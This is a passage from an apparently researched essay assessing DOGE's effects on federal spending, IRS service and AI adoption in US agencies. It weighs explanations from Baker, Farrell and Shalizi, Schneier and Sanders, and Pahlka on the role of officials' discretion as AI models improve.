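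Some of the contracts GAO examined did show potential savings, so the true savings are probably above zero, but nobody can calculate them from the website. Federal spending on contracts, grants and leases rose from $1.97 trillion in fiscal 2024 to $2.04 trillion in fiscal 2025, which began almost four months before DOGE did. Fiscal 2026 is a fairer test, partly because people who took deferred resignation could draw full pay until 30 September 2025 or later. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) reports that total outlays rose 6% that year, to a record $7.40 trillion. Interest on the debt accounted for $144 billion of the $386 billion increase.

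Those totals show that DOGE did not bring federal spending down, but not whether spending would have risen faster without it. Even if the whole $110 billion were real and fell in one year, it would be about 1.5% of outlays.

### Service at the IRS

The first tax season after DOGE arrived went normally. GAO's *Management of Agency Reforms and Workforce Planning Needed to Address Severe Risks* (2026) found that the IRS took 16 days to process paper returns in 2025, down from 20 the year before. This is little evidence of how the staff cuts affected the agency, because it had exempted critical filing-season jobs from them. The exemption was reported by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), quoted in Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts*. By December 2025 the backlog in key return-processing programmes was 129% above its pre-pandemic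 level. TIGTA (2026) attributed the recent increase to both the staff cuts and that autumn's government shutdown.

The 2026 season was a harder test, since the IRS had 27% fewer staff and a large new tax law to apply. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2026), who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS, judged the season "largely successful". The agency processed nearly 139 million individual returns and issued more than 90 million refunds. However, the Advocate said that people who needed help from the IRS "often struggled to get it", as quoted in Bramwell's (2026) *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*.

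Paper filers did worst. They waited nearly three times as long for refunds as in 2025, and the average telephone wait rose from three minutes to eight, according to Legis1's summary of a later GAO report. For the first six weeks of the season, the IRS's system for individual paper returns could not process the new year's returns, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS staffing cuts delayed paper returns and refunds, report says*. MeriTalk reports that GAO attributed this to the loss of experienced staff who bought the agency's technology, which delayed updates to the processing systems.

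This case shows job losses delaying a technical project, which the evidence from 2025 had not. It supports Baker's view that updating the IRS's computers takes more than technical knowledge, but the missing knowledge was about procurement. Nobody has shown that the delay came from the legal and historical oddities of the Master File, which Baker's launch essay stresses. Ordinary bad management could also explain it, since the IRS lost procurement staff just before it needed to buy something.

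The delays also fell mainly on returns and taxpayers that needed a person's attention, much as Baker's argument about discretion would predict. But a simpler explanation is that paper takes more labour and the IRS had less of it. Evidence that examiners with less time decided unusual cases wrongly would be a better sign of lost judgment, but processing times don't show such errors. The National Taxpayer Advocate made a related point in the preface to the June report, that the number of automated transactions is not a sufficient measure of success.

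A search found no comparable before-and-after figures on Social Security claims. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government*, put deaths among people awaiting disability decisions at 30,000 a year and warned that DOGE's cuts might double them. That forecast needs checking against later figures.

### How far AI has taken over

Federal agencies publish inventories of their uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% from 2024 and about five times the number in 2023. Nearly 60% of the uses with a reported stage of development were still in a pilot or an earlier stage.

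The count is rough because some agencies listed ordinary statistical languages such as R as separate uses, and because the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report. The inventory also leaves out AI that DOGE deployed itself, a serious gap for anyone trying to judge DOGE.

The inventory does not separate tools that help staff from tools that replace them. The closest category is "high-impact," for uses whose output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action with serious consequences. Agencies gave that label to 445 uses, or 12.3%. Most of the rest presumably help officials, as do State Chat, the State Department's chatbot, and USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try out models.

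Agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently, however. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement withheld the label if a use's output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection marked such uses as high-impact. Agencies also downgraded 32 uses between 2024 and 2025, including software that sorts threats at FBI field offices. The label may miss some systems that in effect make the decisions, because an official who almost always accepts the software's answer can still count as the person deciding. It also covers medical tools that do not replace the doctor.

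None of this suggests that AI took over the work of the quarter of a million people who left. At the US Agency for International Development, which lost 97% of its staff within weeks, much of the work stopped. Nextgov's commentary *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers*, co-written by Kristen Cordell, who worked at the State Department until August 2025, calls the cuts "political, not technological". The government licensed ChatGPT to every agency for a dollar in August 2025, months after the dismissals began. At the IRS, both outside vendors and software took over some of the work, according to Legis1.

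### Whether DOGE slowed adoption down

In January 2026 Brookings argued that DOGE may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI, even though the White House was telling them to hurry. Its best evidence is the loss of technical staff. About a quarter of the government's AI-specific job advertisements since 2016 dated from 2024 or later, so many of the new specialists were still on probation, and easy to dismiss, when the firings began. The cuts, which included the closure of 18F and upheaval at the US Digital Service, also removed technologists who had spent years reducing agencies' resistance to new software.

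The article's other evidence is about trust. DOGE had tied AI to job cuts, so employees who might have welcomed the tools saw them as a threat to their jobs, and some may have delayed or quietly blocked pilot projects. Several courts found that DOGE affiliates had looked at private records without being able to explain a legitimate need, which may make agencies warier of sharing data.

Much of this is plausible but unproven. Job advertisements don't show how many people were hired, and the fuller Brookings report in April acknowledges that it is unclear how many of the new AI staff left. Reported uses also rose by 69% in the year when adoption was supposed to be getting harder. Clearer reporting rules account for some of that increase, but probably not all of it. Both findings could be right if adoption would have grown faster without DOGE, or if agencies added mostly easy uses and avoided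 the difficult ones.

The finding fits Baker's launch essay, in which he treats computerisation as a matter of negotiation and conflict as much as technology. But Brookings wants agencies to adopt more AI responsibly, while Baker's later essays focus on what an organisation loses when it uses software to work faster.

### Competing explanations

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, attribute the decision to dismiss staff before the software was ready partly to speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at almost any mental task. Farrell (2026) writes in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* that some people who expect AGI see a bureaucracy as a chain for carrying out orders, and think its main fault is that lower levels fail to do what the top wants. If that is right and AGI is close, software will soon carry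 out the orders better than officials do, and the officials are mostly an obstacle.

This explanation fits the order of events and the Foundation for American Innovation's *DOGEmaxing*, but an administration that simply wanted a smaller government would have acted in much the same order. Farrell accepts that AI speculation was only one justification among several, and doubts that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had been reading the online manifestos behind some of that speculation.

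Baker and Farrell largely agree on the main point, that officials do useful work that a chart of orders and procedures leaves out. Baker's warning in *Context Widows* against making the technology the protagonist doesn't count against Farrell and Shalizi, because they are describing what people believed about AI. Baker and Farrell disagree over whether organisations can admit that they need discretion. Farrell describes reformers who openly say that officials should have more autonomy, which would be difficult if Baker's bureaucratic double bind were as hard to escape as *Kill Chain* suggests.

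Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, blame DOGE's aims. They argue that a better-run DOGE could have coordinated the AI projects that agencies already had and made each agency publish how it would protect people's rights. For example, AI could have done a first review of the documents in disability claims and shortened the queue.

Schneier and Sanders think AI can be separated from the people who build, run and profit from it. Baker argues nearly the opposite in his account of the IRS as a cyborg bureaucracy, at least about software that an agency has used for decades. In the disability example, if AI reads the files first, examiners could spend the time saved on difficult claims, or the agency could get rid of the examiners. Baker complained that the military made the second choice with Maven. Good aims would help only if they lasted through several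 budgets, and by then the agency might have rebuilt its jobs and procedures around the tool.

Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America, thinks the system was already failing before DOGE. Roughly Daily reprinted much of Pahlka's argument in *The greatest danger in times of turbulence is not the turbulence* (2026). Pahlka criticizes the government's "operating model", the rules and assumptions that shape how agencies hire, buy and deliver. Pahlka distinguishes reforms that prepare the way for a new model from those that keep the old one going by relieving the pressure on it, and puts much of Code for America's own work in the second group.

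In March 2025, Kwon (2025) reported Pahlka's criticism of DOGE's methods in *She co-founded the office that became DOGE. Now, she sees ‘irresponsible transformation.’* Pahlka nevertheless holds that DOGE "made the brittleness of the current operating model impossible to ignore". The IRS only partly supports this claim. Its paper processing broke down after it lost more than a quarter of its staff, but it still got most refunds out, which a brittle agency could not have done. Its weaknesses were also already known, because the Master File had failed on the 2018 filing deadline. DOGE probably did more to make reform politically possible than to reveal anything new about how the government operates.

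Baker's history helps explain why agencies keep patching the old model, since the rules, jobs and software make one another hard to change. ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka* makes a similar point about politics, that nearly every dysfunctional policy benefits somebody who will defend it. But Baker treats union agreements as a fact that any replacement for the Master File must deal with, while Pahlka treats union-backed bans on AI in public services as obstacles that will leave the people who most depend on government worse off.

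In *AI in government*, Lewis (2026) agrees with Pahlka on the order of work, arguing that AI may amplify an agency's inefficiencies unless its structure changes too. Kevin Hawickhorst's *Eisenhower's Bureaucrats*, which Roughly Daily also excerpts, describes an older precedent for change from within, a programme that the Bureau of the Budget began around 1942 to teach supervisors to chart their own procedures and remove pointless steps. The programme relied on what the bureau called their "great reservoir of unused practical knowledge". This open reliance fits poorly with the double bind, although it is easier to admit to improving a procedure than to departing from it in a particular case.

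### Better models and officials' discretion

AI models are far more capable in late 2026 than when DOGE began, which weakens Baker's argument that encoded bureaucracy fails on cases that don't fit its rules. A current language model can read a taxpayer's letter, compare it with the statute and point out where the case doesn't fit, perhaps more reliably than a tired examiner. If an agency keeps officials only because software can't spot exceptions, its reason for keeping them gets weaker every year.

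Some reasons for keeping human officials don't depend on the model's ability. The reviewers who approved the Belgrade embassy strike had no independent source of facts, and a brilliant model working from the same database would have had the same problem. Brookings notes that when a system recommends refusing somebody a benefit, staff may find its reasoning harder to explain or reproduce than an ordinary database query. Officials can also object to instructions from above. People who think a bureaucracy exists to carry out the leader's orders will see a capable model that never objects as an improvement, so better models will probably sharpen the disagreement over whether officials should be able to object.

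Agencies could measure how much of an examiner's judgment a model can replace by giving both the same old cases, including some later overturned on appeal. The public record doesn't yet show much testing of any kind. More than 85% of the high-impact uses agencies had deployed by 2025 lacked some required information about safeguards, such as testing before deployment, monitoring and appeals. As the models improve, officials will have fewer reasons to overrule them, and a tool that began as an aid could end up making the decisions without any change to its inventory entry.
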